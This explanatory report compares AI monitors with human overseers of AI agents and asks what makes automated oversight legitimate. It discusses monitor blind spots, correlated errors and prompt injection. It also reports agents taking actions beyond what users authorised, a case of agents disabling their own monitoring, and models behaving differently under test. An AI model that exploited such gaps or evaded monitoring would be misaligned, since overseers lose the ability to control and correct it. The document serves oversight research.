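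In-Mind calls the Act's approach to human oversight empirically naive at best, because it relies on people to reduce risks despite little evidence that they can. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to test the overseers. A reviewer could have every ability the article lists and still dismiss one true alarm in ten.

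## Is automated monitoring of AI more reliable than human monitoring?

AI monitoring is more reliable for some narrow jobs. An AI monitor catches far more of the clearly dangerous commands than ordinary users who approve an agent's actions one by one, and AI checks facts somewhat better than paid non-experts. On harder judgements, people and AI score about the same but make different mistakes. For long, difficult work that people can't easily check, no good comparison seems to exist.

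### One dangerous command among many safe ones

The most direct comparison is an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and an AI monitor stopped 89%. The testers were working in a practice environment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on whether they would stop dangerous commands. The researchers had planted these commands, so there was no doubt that each one should be stopped.

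Anthropic's figures show how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Monitor blocked the command | Monitor allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If either the testers or the monitor could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones. This is hardly more than the monitor alone, because the testers caught only 5% of the commands that the monitor allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The testers also tired, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat.

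Everyday use allows a rough estimate of the testers' missing false-alarm rate. Users approve 97% of real permission prompts. If nearly all prompts are for safe commands, people's false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. The earlier version of the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on the work of Anthropic's staff. The two samples contain different actions, and users may reject a safe command because they have changed their minds, so this is only weak evidence that the monitor makes both kinds of mistake less often.

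The testers might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk. But real users don't seem very careful either. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. People do push back when they have something more substantial to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about taste, not safety, but a person may be more useful reviewing one plan than 200 commands.

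Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI grader found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used different modes for different work, and because the percentages leave out any sessions the safety systems didn't flag.

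### How much the test matters

Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for the earlier version comes from only 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

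In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The person who made the request would know whether they meant that, so an attentive user has an advantage that general skill cannot replace.

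OpenAI tested its Codex reviewer mostly on invented cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions resulting from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. It also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. That last figure treats the user's approval as the right answer, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so the reviewer may have been right not to approve some of the remaining 0.9%. OpenAI did not publish how people performed on any of these tests.

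Claude Code's monitor did much worse in an independent test. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 81% of unauthorised actions and wrongly blocked 19.8% of authorised ones when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous. Many of the missed actions were never sent to the monitor, but it also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did review.

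| Test | Dangerous or unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|
| Codex: invented prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Claude Code: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code: outside testers' attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| Codex: invented overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Claude Code: planted commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Claude Code: 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code: deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

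The versions tested also differ, but most of this range probably comes from the choice of cases. Claude Code's monitor does well when a command looks dangerous in itself and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. People might also do badly on the ambiguous requests, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A good test result can also be due mostly to the monitored model rather than the monitor. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the monitor on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the monitor off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it.

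### From CriticGPT to everyday code review

AI was already finding more bugs than paid reviewers in 2024. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out faults in code. They tested it as follows:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and wrote down what they had done. They could try their bugs on an AI critic first, and OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that it sometimes missed.
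2. CriticGPT, ordinary ChatGPT and other contractors each reviewed the code. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language, and took about 50 minutes per piece.
3. Contractors who knew what the bug was, but not who had written each review, judged whether the review had caught it.

Both AI systems caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, even though the bugs were chosen partly to fool an AI. McAleese and colleagues attribute the humans' lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. They don't claim that the AI systems would have caught more bugs than the best programmers.

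In 2024, AI critics caught more problems than people did, but they also reported many more that were trivial or didn't exist. Contractors who wrote reviews with CriticGPT's help caught about as many problems as it did alone and made fewer false claims.

OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use, which can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss more bugs so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a noisy tool. By their reasoning, a comment is worth making only if

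*pS* > *V* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

where *p* is the chance that the comment is right, *S* is the cost that fixing a real bug saves, *V* is the cost of checking the comment and *F* is the extra damage from a false alarm. If a real bug would waste an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, then *p* must be above about 21%. Below that level, the reviewer should keep quiet about suspicions that are sometimes correct.

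By October 2025 the AI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Programmers within the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This shows that the tool is useful, but not that it outperforms people, since nobody asked human reviewers to check the same changes separately. One of OpenAI's tests couldn't have shown that either, because it measured how many bugs the AI found among those people had already confirmed.

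People also miss defects in AI-written code. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing coding agents. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their success at finding defects varied greatly between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same, so it was little help in deciding which work needed a second look.

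### Checking facts and judging behaviour

The AI's lead is smaller in fact-checking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared an AI fact-checker with 475 online workers who had no special fact-checking skill. They were tested on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model, for which careful human raters had supplied the right answers. The AI, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people.

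On the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, the people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that on the other sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and the people about 82%. Sending only the uncertain sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This worked because the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to when it might be wrong, so it doesn't protect against errors the AI makes with high confidence.

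*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison, with 416 online workers and 3,957 items. The tasks, all with reliable answer keys, included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception by AI and checking facts. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model.

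The scores were nearly tied partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They wanted room for people and AI to help each other, so they left out tasks on which an AI scored 70% or more in a trial run. On one excluded task, finding hidden backdoors in code, an AI scored 95.8%. The result therefore applies to tasks that are hard for AI and is little evidence of which monitor is better overall. It is also unclear which monitor would let through more harm, because for the whole set of tasks Shi and colleagues report accuracy but not separate detection and false-alarm rates.

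People and Sonnet made quite different mistakes, however. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%, but choosing between them by confidence achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

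### What scalable oversight asks of a person

The main methods of scalable oversight change the question the human judge has to answer. With AI-written critiques, an AI points to a possible fault and the person decides whether it is real. This is usually easier than finding the fault, but it doesn't help the person with faults the critic misses. In debate, the person picks the winner. This works only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, at least before a judge who can't check everything. Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

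In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker judge, either a person or a small model, labels examples as good or bad, and developers train a stronger model on the labels. They hope the stronger model will learn what the judge was trying to reward without copying the judge's mistakes. The person never has to assess the hardest work directly, but as a result can't easily confirm that the training succeeded.

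All three methods can fail if the help makes people think more like the AI. Shi and colleagues showed some participants three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On items that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, people's accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. People recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help and 81.2% with it. The researchers didn't assign people to the groups at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the drop.

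The form of the AI's help seems to matter. When Jain and colleagues showed raters only the search results and evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, the combined system reached 91.3%. But as the raters gained practice, even this stopped helping.

### Two monitors with the same blind spot

Adding a second AI monitor helps less than its accuracy suggests if both monitors miss the same cases. If each misses a share *q* of harmful actions, they both miss

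*q*² + *φq*(1 − *q*),

where *φ* is the correlation between their errors: 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Shi and colleagues measured a *φ* of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and either model. Two monitors that each missed 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, 4.7% with a correlation of 0.41 and 6.4% with one of 0.60. The measured correlations come from difficult test questions and might be different for everyday monitoring, but they show why a mediocre human can add more than a second good machine.

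AI monitors may share more mistakes with the models they monitor as AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. Buying a monitor from a competitor may not eliminate shared errors, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across vendors too, even when using each vendor's more advanced model.

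At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. In Trębacz and colleagues' 2025 tests, the reviewer found known bugs more often in human-written code than in code by Codex. This could be because the model misses the same kinds of errors when reviewing that it makes when writing, or because the bugs in Codex's code were harder to find.

Some shared errors come from missing information. In small tests reported in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer found all five textbook bugs every time. When code was wrong only because it broke an unstated business rule, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and a panel of models from three different families had the same range. A new employee would probably miss such bugs too, though someone who had worked there for ten years might not. Writing the rules down for the AI could solve much of the problem.

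### When nobody knows the right answer

Researchers who plant a bug or a dangerous command know what a monitor should find, but planted problems differ from natural ones. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues inserted were harder for people to find, and on average more severe, than the natural bugs they used for comparison. Their code samples were also short, whereas a fault in a larger project may be spread over many files.

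Researchers who test monitors on real work usually need people to decide what counts as an error. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) compared AI graders with ten physicians on 3,800 sets of questions and AI-written answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the best AI grader scored 0.694 against the physicians, while one physician scored 0.709 against the rest. An AI with that score might replace one of the physicians. But the score can't show that the AI notices dangers they all miss, because those catches would be scored as errors.

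Other medical comparisons are less favourable to AI. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that no single unmodified model matched the physicians' agreement with each other on all five tasks. On one set of cases, Claude gave an average score of 71% where the physicians gave 88%. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians in judging whether 50 answers were appropriate. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with specialists on which tool was best, but ranked the others differently and exaggerated the gaps between tools. A hospital could use such a judge to find the best tool, but should be more cautious about using one to decide whether a tool is safe.

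Misses are even harder to count in normal use, where nobody has planted test cases for the monitor to catch. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it can't yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

A monitored system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. If it acts safely during tests and less safely in ordinary use, the measured detection rate reflects only its behaviour in tests. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had weakened the systems monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Human monitors face the same problem with an AI that hides what it is doing, so this is a reason to distrust measured detection rates in general rather than to prefer them over automated monitors.

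### Which monitor suits which task

The evidence that AI is better is strongest for spotting clearly dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones, where people's attention fades and the right answer is plain. The evidence also favours AI for finding planted bugs in short programs and checking single factual claims, although the older bug-finding systems raised more false alarms. These studies all compared AI with ordinary users, contractors or online workers. None tested a small team of specialists with plenty of time and a strong reason to care, which is probably what many people imagine when they say they want human oversight.

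AI's advantage over people in grading medical answers and making difficult judgements about AI behaviour is so far mainly speed and cost. That justifies having AI check work that nobody would otherwise read, but not removing people from checks they already do well. The same applies to everyday code review until someone compares how people and AI review the same real changes.

There is no adequate comparison of how often human and automated monitors miss problems or raise false alarms on tasks with ambiguous instructions, large projects with faults spread across many files, or research that experts can't yet assess. Developers need scalable oversight most for these tasks. Members of the public who object to purely automated oversight of such work are therefore objecting to a monitor that isn't known to be safer than a human one.

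## When is it reasonable to prefer a less accurate human overseer?

Preferring a human overseer is easy to justify when nobody knows whether the AI is safer. It is harder to justify when the AI clearly catches more problems, but it can still be reasonable if the human provides something that error rates don't measure, such as a way to contest a decision. Many reasons of this kind support giving people some role in the system, but not necessarily the job of checking every action.

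### Are public fears mistakes or values?

Legal scholars and psychologists argued about this for other hazards after the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein published *Laws of Fear* (2005). He held that people judge risks by quick, emotional rules of thumb, so a vivid accident makes a hazard seem common and a frightening outcome makes people ignore how unlikely it is. As he wrote in *Misfearing* (2006), people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He proposed giving more power to expert agencies that weigh costs against benefits and that politicians can't easily interfere with.

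The best argument for this view is that when risks are misjudged, people die who would not have chosen to die for a mistake. Sunstein argued that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their blunders. If someone opposes a safety measure only because they have the facts wrong, overruling them gives them what they would have wanted if they had known the facts.

The Yale law professor Dan Kahan and three colleagues, including Paul Slovic, argued in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people form beliefs about risk that fit their idea of a good society. On this view, leaving risk to experts removes some errors but also separates the law from what citizens value. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), Kahan gives the example of nuclear waste. Some people are troubled by what leaving a growing pile of poison to future generations shows about us. Estimating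 the chance that those generations will find a solution doesn't address that concern. Experts know more about the size of a risk, but they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

Kahan and Slovic tested their view with an experiment on nanotechnology. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. If feelings only stand in for missing information, they should matter less among people who know more. Instead, they mattered more, both among people who already knew something and among those who received information from the researchers. Kahan doesn't consider this conclusive. Another possible explanation is that people who learn about a technology bring their feelings and opinions into line with each other.

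In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan traces a later experiment back to the dispute. The experiment asked people to interpret a table of invented results. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it more accurately. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped much more if the right answer suited their politics. Careful thinking therefore doesn't always correct a mistaken belief about risk, contrary to what Sunstein's account would suggest.

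Sunstein replied that cultural beliefs about risk themselves result from limited reasoning, partly because people pick up beliefs from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that anyone committed to democracy can't simply dismiss such beliefs as errors. A fear that expresses a value deserves consideration, but we may still reject the value after examining it. Kahan accepts that the values behind a fear can be bad. For example, patients who calmly accept the larger risks of surgery but fear catching HIV from the surgeon may be expressing disapproval of people they associate with AIDS.

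### Applying the dispute to an AI monitor

Sunstein's side would begin with how many more dangerous commands people let through. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, people would let through 864 of every 1,000 and the monitor 110. If someone prefers human overseers only because they remember a news story about a rogue AI, their mistake lets through 754 more dangerous commands. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) add in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people may resist algorithms most in grave decisions, such as bail or the treatment of critically ill patients. If algorithms make those decisions better than people do, resistance does the most harm there because the stakes are highest.

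Kahan's side would answer that these figures measure how many commands get through, which doesn't settle who should have power over AI. A citizen could believe both figures and still object to machines supervised only by other machines, or to bearing a risk they were never asked to accept. This objection is strong when the monitored AI decides who gets welfare, but weak when it renames files on somebody's own laptop.

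Neither Kahan's argument nor Sunstein's fully applies to AI oversight. Kahan's best evidence comes from issues that divide cultural groups, but AP-NORC found that Democrats and Republicans put similar weight on keeping AI under human control. Sunstein relied on experts who know how large a risk is, and no such experts exist yet for the hardest AI work. He also suggested that changing the subject might be a government's best way to calm fears of an unlikely danger, because even reassurance can raise alarm. That would be bad advice for a new kind of monitor, because silence would also hide real failures.

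One way to tell whether a preference reflects a person's values or a mistake is to ask whether they would keep it if they believed the error rates. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, much of the preference for human decision-makers came from people who thought humans do better, so Sunstein's principle would give it little weight. Sunstein and Gaffe recommend showing such people solid data, which persuaded many but not all participants in *In Praise of Computation*. They also recognise that some people value making their own choices, even bad ones. That is a reason to prefer one's own judgement to a machine's, but most people affected by an AI agent would be relying on a reviewer they have never met.

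### Accepted, justified or both

"Legitimacy" can mean that people accept an authority's right to decide, or that the authority's power is justified. Pollsters can measure acceptance, but showing that power is justified requires an argument, since people may accept an authority that has lied to them or reject one that treats them well.

An authority can be defended by its results or by its procedure. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally justified if following it would help people act on the reasons that apply to them better than following their own judgement would. On that view, a monitor's accuracy counts heavily in its favour. David Estlund objected in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule, and argued that political power also needs a justification that people with different reasonable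 outlooks could accept.

A monitor can pass one of these tests and fail another, as four invented cases show.

| Arrangement | Results | Procedure | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company secretly uses an accurate AI monitor | Good | Poor: those affected don't know and can't appeal | Yes, because nobody has heard of it |
| An audited AI monitor with a working appeals process has one widely reported failure | Good | Good | No |
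| An elected council openly chooses human reviewers, who miss most problems | Poor | Good | Yes |
| A tired reviewer approves everything unread | Poor | Poor | Yes, while people assume the reviewer is checking |

A developer that wants acceptance most cheaply might choose the tired reviewer, which is why acceptance alone is a poor goal.

### A British experiment on efficiency and control

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) tested how people react when a state hands work to AI. They started from principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when someone (the principal) delegates a task to an agent whose work they can't fully observe. A more capable agent is more useful, but if its skill far exceeds the principal's, the principal may be unable to judge or overrule it.

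Wuttke and colleagues recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through an online panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, on tax returns, welfare claims and the risk of releasing defendants on bail. For each, the researchers assigned them at random to one of five versions:

- **Human:** officials do the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes.
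- **Benefits:** AI makes the work faster and cheaper.
- **Dependency:** AI brings the same benefits, but the state no longer has the staff to manage without it.
- **Contestability:** AI brings the same benefits, but people can hardly challenge its decisions.
- **Assessability:** AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can find out how it decides.

Participants then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control, both on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the human version, the benefits version raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71 (95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.40 to 0.62), but it also raised the sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.50 (95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 0.48). Both increases are unlikely to be due to chance.

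When the description included one of the three drawbacks, trust fell below its level in the human version and the sense of lost control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues use the term "failure by success" for the danger that early gains encourage governments to use more AI until people notice what they have given up.

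The wording probably enlarged these effects. One of the two trust questions was about "quick and good decisions", so describing faster service was likely to raise trust scores. The contestability version of the tax story mentioned "an anonymous machine", and one of the control questions was about "anonymous forces beyond my control". The dependency version described serious errors that had already happened. No version described officials who were equally hard to challenge or replace, so the experiment can't show that people mind these faults more in a machine than in a bureaucracy. The AI also did the officials' work instead of monitoring another AI, and the tax story included no error rates for the AI or the officials. The experiment shows that people can trust a more efficient system while feeling less in control of it, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they would give up to regain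 control.

### Someone must answer for mistakes

When a bank clerk makes a serious mistake, the bank can demand an explanation and dismiss the clerk. An AI monitor can't lose a job, so people may want a human overseer who is accountable for the problems they miss.

The best reply is that the company that built or installed the monitor can answer for it, as Nolla must in Utah, and can usually pay more compensation than a reviewer could. But a family may also want an explanation from someone who looked at their case, and a manager who only chose the software can't give one.

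Putting a person in the loop can also make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several high-profile accidents and their press coverage, and found that people may blame a human who had little control over what the automated system did. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

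If a company held reviewers like Anthropic's testers responsible for every command they approved, it would blame them for most of the dangerous commands, even though the company decided how many prompts they saw and how much time they had. The company would also have less reason to improve the system, because someone else would be held responsible for its failures.

Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that some employees may follow an algorithm so that they can blame it if things go wrong. Accountability is therefore a good reason to prefer a human overseer only if that person has the time, information and authority to act differently.

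### The people affected must be able to object

A person who loses a benefit because of a machine's decision needs a way to contest it. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the AI, such as a judge or caseworker. For Ji, the central question is whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. A caseworker could conscientiously check every alert from a fraud monitor and still give claimants no chance to reply.

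Ji also points out that methods for helping people respond to an algorithm usually tell them what to change to get a better result, and take the algorithm's goal for granted. If a monitor flags a claimant for moving house too often, the claimant may want to argue that moving is no sign of fraud, rather than get advice on moving less.

Suppose that human reviewers wrongly block 500 of 10,000 honest claims and that appeals correct half of those mistakes. An AI monitor wrongly blocks only 300, but nobody can appeal. Human review then leaves 250 honest claims blocked, 50 fewer than the AI monitor, which is a reason to prefer it despite its less accurate first check. The best reply is that people can hear appeals against the AI monitor's decisions without making the first check themselves.

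| First check | Wrongly blocked | Still blocked after any appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with appeals | 500 | 250 |
| AI, without appeals | 300 | 300 |
| AI, with appeals | 300 | 150 |

It is reasonable to prefer the less accurate humans to an AI whose decisions are final. But the best arrangement in this example is for the AI to check first and humans to hear appeals.

The appeals have to work, though. In the tax story that Wuttke and colleagues used, AI also did the first review of objections, and taxpayers could reach a human only by going to court. Appeals also do little for people whom a monitor fails to protect. If an AI agent leaks someone's medical records and the monitor misses it, there is no decision to appeal, and the victim may never find out.

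Being able to contest a decision may matter more to whether AI oversight is justified than to whether people accept it. In the British study of welfare claims by Dong and colleagues, telling people about redress made no significant difference to whether they preferred the AI. People wrongly refused welfare would still have a strong claim to a hearing.

### One shared failure can be worse than many separate ones

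Human reviewers in different organisations mostly make different mistakes at different times, but thousands of copies of one AI monitor can all miss the same attack on the same day. People may reasonably fear such a widespread failure, even if it is rare and the monitor causes less harm on average.

Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each rely on their own human reviewer, who has a 2% chance per year of letting through a command that wipes the hospital's records. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, about 20 hospitals lose their records in an average year, and almost never more than 35. Suppose instead that all the hospitals use one AI monitor, which has a 1% chance per year of failing at every hospital at once. The average falls to 10 hospitals a year, but in about one year in 100 all 1,000 hospitals lose their records, and in the other years none do.

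Let *p* be the yearly chance that a human reviewer fails, *q* the chance that the shared monitor fails, and *k* how many times worse it is for failures to happen together than separately. With *N* hospitals, the expected yearly harm is *Np* with human reviewers and *kNq* with the monitor, so the human reviewers are better if

*k* > *p* / *q*.

Here *p*/*q* is 2. The less reliable reviewers are the better choice if losing every hospital's records at once is more than twice as bad as losing the same number one by one. That seems likely, since patients can go elsewhere when 20 hospitals lose their records but not when all of them do. If the monitor were 20 times as reliable as the reviewers, a simultaneous failure would have to be more than 20 times as bad for the reviewers to be the better choice.

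The best reply is that hospitals could use different monitors, and that human reviewers aren't fully independent either, because a misleading screen could fool everyone who sees it. But Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini that different monitors share many of their errors, so buying from several companies would help less than one might hope.

It is also very hard to know *q*. If a shared monitor ran for ten years without a general failure, its yearly chance of having one could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. Each hospital's thousands of routine checks would add little information about that chance, because they mostly test situations the monitor can handle.

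### Outsiders can't check the developer's figures

The developer of an AI monitor chooses the test cases, holds the records of what the monitor missed, and gains from publishing a high detection rate. Someone who can't check the published rate may reasonably assume that the true rate is lower.

Suppose that a company reports a detection rate of 90%. You think there is a 60% chance that this is right for your work and a 40% chance that the true rate there is only 40%. You should then expect the monitor to catch

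0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

of harmful actions. If you have good evidence that a human reviewer catches 75% with no more false alarms, you should choose the human, even though the advertised rate favours the machine. Such doubts are not far-fetched, since Claude Code's monitor did far worse in an outside test than in Anthropic's own.

The strongest reply is that people rarely check human overseers either. Few organisations publish how often their reviewers miss something, and Anthropic's testers did far worse than most people would probably have guessed. People can be familiar with human error without knowing how common it is. This reason justifies preferring the human only when there is better evidence about that human than about the machine.

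Outsiders could test Claude Code's monitor because anyone can use the product. They can't test a monitor that a developer uses only on its own unreleased models, where a mistake might matter more.

### A society may be unable to take control back

If a monitor works well, organisations will stop training and paying people to do its job, and those who remain will lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned. If the monitor then fails, or its owner triples the price or changes what it blocks, there may be nobody left to replace it. In the tax story about dependency, the authority had dismissed so many auditors that it couldn't find the cause of the AI's errors. Airlines had other aircraft to fly when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, but a government with only one monitor might have to keep using it despite a known fault.

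People can reasonably accept some extra errors from human overseers now to avoid losing control, much as they pay for insurance. The loss of control would also bind future citizens, who have no say in the decision.

But making humans the main overseers to preserve their skills would lead to many more mistakes than the regular manual practice Bainbridge suggested. With the detection rates from Anthropic's experiment, giving people 5% of the commands to check by themselves would raise the number missed from 110 to about 148 in every 1,000 dangerous ones. Giving people all of them would raise it to 864. A small reserve of reviewers might still be too few to take over in an emergency, and people who keep the skill might lack the political power to use it. For example, a government with plenty of trained reviewers might have no legal right to switch off a private company's monitor.

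### If the monitor really is more accurate

Suppose an independent body with full access proved that an AI monitor's errors do less harm than those of the best available human reviewers. Doubts about the developer's figures would no longer be a reason to prefer the humans. Neither would the fear of a shared failure, but only if the proof covered rare disasters and the added harm of failing everywhere at once. An ordinary test of detection and false-alarm rates would not address that fear.

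Even with a very accurate AI monitor, people would still need to be able to contest decisions, because the monitor would wrong some of them and its average performance doesn't address their complaints. The concern about taking back control would remain too, and might grow, because the better a monitor is, the less reason organisations have to keep people who could replace it. A proof about today's version also doesn't cover next year's version or a new owner. It would still be reasonable to demand accountability, but mainly from companies and officials. That demand would not justify having a less accurate person approve every command, particularly if that person would mostly be there to take the blame.

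The reasons that hold up call for people who can hear objections, answer for the system and shut it down, but they don't require a human to do the AI monitor's work. A community might still choose a human monitor, knowing how many more harms would get through. If its members chose openly and bear those harms themselves, Sunstein's complaint about blunders doesn't apply, and outsiders would need a reason other than accuracy to overrule them. This defence fails when the harms fall on people who had no part in the choice, as they often would with an AI agent that can access other people's data.

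## What arrangements could make automated oversight of AI legitimate?

The easiest arrangement to justify would leave most of the checking to an AI monitor, keep human approval for a few irreversible actions, and let outsiders test the monitor and publish what they find. AI companies have begun to try parts of this. Little is known about whether it would make the public more willing to accept automated oversight.

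### Four ways to divide the work

People can approve every action, review only the actions a monitor flags, or audit a random sample afterwards, or they can set the rules, test the monitor and keep the power to shut the system down. We can compare the drawbacks of these options using the earlier example of an AI monitor that checks 10,000 actions, flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raises 100 false alarms.

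The table assumes that a person needs ten seconds to glance at an action and two minutes to examine it properly. Reviewers stop 13.6% of harmful actions at a glance, as Anthropic's testers did, and 90% when they examine each action properly. They wrongly dismiss 10% of true alarms when reviewing flags. Testing the monitor involves writing and running 300 test cases at ten minutes each.

| Arrangement | What the person decides | Hours of work | Harmful actions let through |
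|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action at a glance | Whether each action goes ahead, with little idea of what it does | 28 | 86 |
| Approve every action after a proper look | Whether each action goes ahead | 333 | 10 |
| Review flagged actions | Whether to uphold each of 195 alarms | 6.5 | about 15 |
| Audit 500 cleared actions at random | Whether to keep, adjust or replace the monitor | 17 | 5 |
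| Set rules, test the monitor, hold the off switch | What the AI may do, and whether it runs at all | 50 per version | 5 |

Requiring a person to approve every action gives them the most power in theory. But reviewing each action properly would take more than eight working weeks, and 90% is a generous estimate for someone who has spent weeks reading harmless commands. The best argument for this arrangement is that users know what they meant by a request, which a monitor can only infer.

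A person who reviews only the cases a monitor flags can reduce false alarms but can't catch what the monitor misses.

An auditor who reads actions afterwards can't undo a password leak and can only decide what to do with the monitor from then on. But the audit sample doesn't have to grow with the traffic. With a million actions, reviewing flags would take 650 hours, while a 500-case audit would still take 17. A sample that size will usually contain none of a good monitor's misses, but if the monitor deteriorated until it missed half of the harmful actions, the auditor would find at least one miss about nine times in ten.

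Planted tests measure the miss rate much more precisely than random reading does, because every planted case is harmful. If the monitor misses 15 of 300 planted commands, its true miss rate for commands of that kind is probably between 3% and 8%. But testers can plant only the harms they have thought of, and random reading sometimes finds others, so a careful organisation would do both. The off switch limits how long a failure lasts. If a faulty monitor lets through 50 harmful actions a day, each day's delay in switching it off allows another 50.

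Setting the rules includes deciding how many false alarms to accept for each miss prevented. That question is only partly technical, and a regulator or an elected council could answer it without reading the commands being monitored. This decision is probably the public's most realistic way to have a say in what a monitor does.

The low figures in the last two rows depend entirely on how well the monitor works. If it missed 81 of the 100 harmful actions, the same rate as Claude Code's monitor in an outside test, those arrangements would be almost as bad as approving everything at a glance.

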